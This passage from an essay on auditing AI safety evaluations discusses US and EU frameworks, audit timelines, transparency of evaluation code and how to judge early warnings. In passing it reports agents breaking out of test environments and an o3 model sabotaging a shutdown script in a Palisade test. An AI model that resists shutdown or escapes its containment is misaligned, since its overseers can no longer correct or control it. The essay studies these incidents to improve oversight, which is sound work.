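NIST has since published another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. NIST is accepting comments on it until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.

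After the summer's break-ins, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued advice that would help auditors more directly. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including collecting and retaining evidence, securing the software that monitors agents, and verifying containment before restarting them. An evaluator who followed this advice would have better records for an auditor to examine, but the practices don't entitle an outside auditor to see those records.

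The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their most advanced models rigorously enough for others to reproduce the results, and to use independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored the tests, and give it random samples of the model's outputs. Signing is voluntary, although the AI Act behind the code is binding. The detailed reports go to the office, so other readers get a summary at most.

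The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Companies could keep such a general pledge without giving auditors access to any evaluation's code.

The White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the text was still unreleased. Auditors can't use the framework as a standard until they can read it.

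### Are audits too slow?

METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks. A developer might release a new model in that time, and the audit would then describe an old one.

But that assessment covered research across a whole company. Someone with the invented report's code and logs could find both faults in a few days. The verdict can also come in stages, with a cautious sentence after an hour of reading and a better one after a week of work.

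Preparing for an audit can reveal problems before the auditor reads anything. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search for break-ins had missed. One of those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, raises a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. On this view, outsiders should mostly investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, as scientists do. That seems right for a broad claim such as "our models are under control", but an auditor can already check a narrow claim about 200 runs of one test.

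Cotra's argument for publishing evidence applies to auditors too, so an auditor who asks for an author's code should be ready to show their own. Cotra acknowledges that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face described its methods but didn't share its prompts, "and certainly not our code". Those prompts and code can contain faults like any others. Ghosh (2026) writes in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that evaluations in general are harder for others to examine when their methods, code and data are private.

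### Can critics find fault with any code?

A finding can usually still be cited after an audit has found faults in the code behind it. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist found gaps in the reporting of all ten benchmarks it covered, so a fault alone is weak evidence that a finding is wrong. A company whose model did badly in a test could commission an audit, publish a list of 30 problems and make readers think the test was worthless.

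The remedy is to require every criticism to state the fault, the runs it affected, and its effect on the claim's direction, size or scope. A critic who can't supply the last two has a reason to investigate but not to reject the result. In the invented report, "the rule engine alters actions" is incomplete because it states only the fault. A complete version would be "The rule engine imposed 4 of the 12 harmful actions, and removing them lowers the rate from 6% to 4%", which the authors can check and answer.

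Auditors should also apply the same list of checks to alarming and reassuring findings. Otherwise, findings that somebody dislikes will get more thorough audits.

### Would strict audits silence early warnings?

The first people to notice dangerous behaviour may have only a rough script and a few dozen runs, with no money for more. If they had to pass a week-long audit before saying anything, some warnings would come too late.

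Anthropic's first report on the break-ins shows that a hurried warning can be useful. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it published the first three on 30 July after a faster but incomplete search. Waiting for a complete search would have left other developers unaware that their own tests might be exposed, but the haste meant that the first account needed correcting.

The four verdicts allow such warnings. To claim that a model did something at least once, researchers need only one trajectory in which the model, and not the harness, did it. The conflicting instructions in Palisade's prompt were a reason to withhold the claim about self-preservation, but not a reason to withhold the observation that o3 had sabotaged the shutdown script. "Cite only as a result about this harness" is often the right verdict for a first report, and other researchers can still use such a report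 to try the test themselves.

A claim that a model is safe needs a stricter audit, because the claim covers all the runs in which nothing seemed to happen, including those that crashed or stopped early. Such a claim is also usually easier to audit in time, because a company that wants to cite a low harm rate before releasing a model already has the code and logs and can choose when to announce the result.
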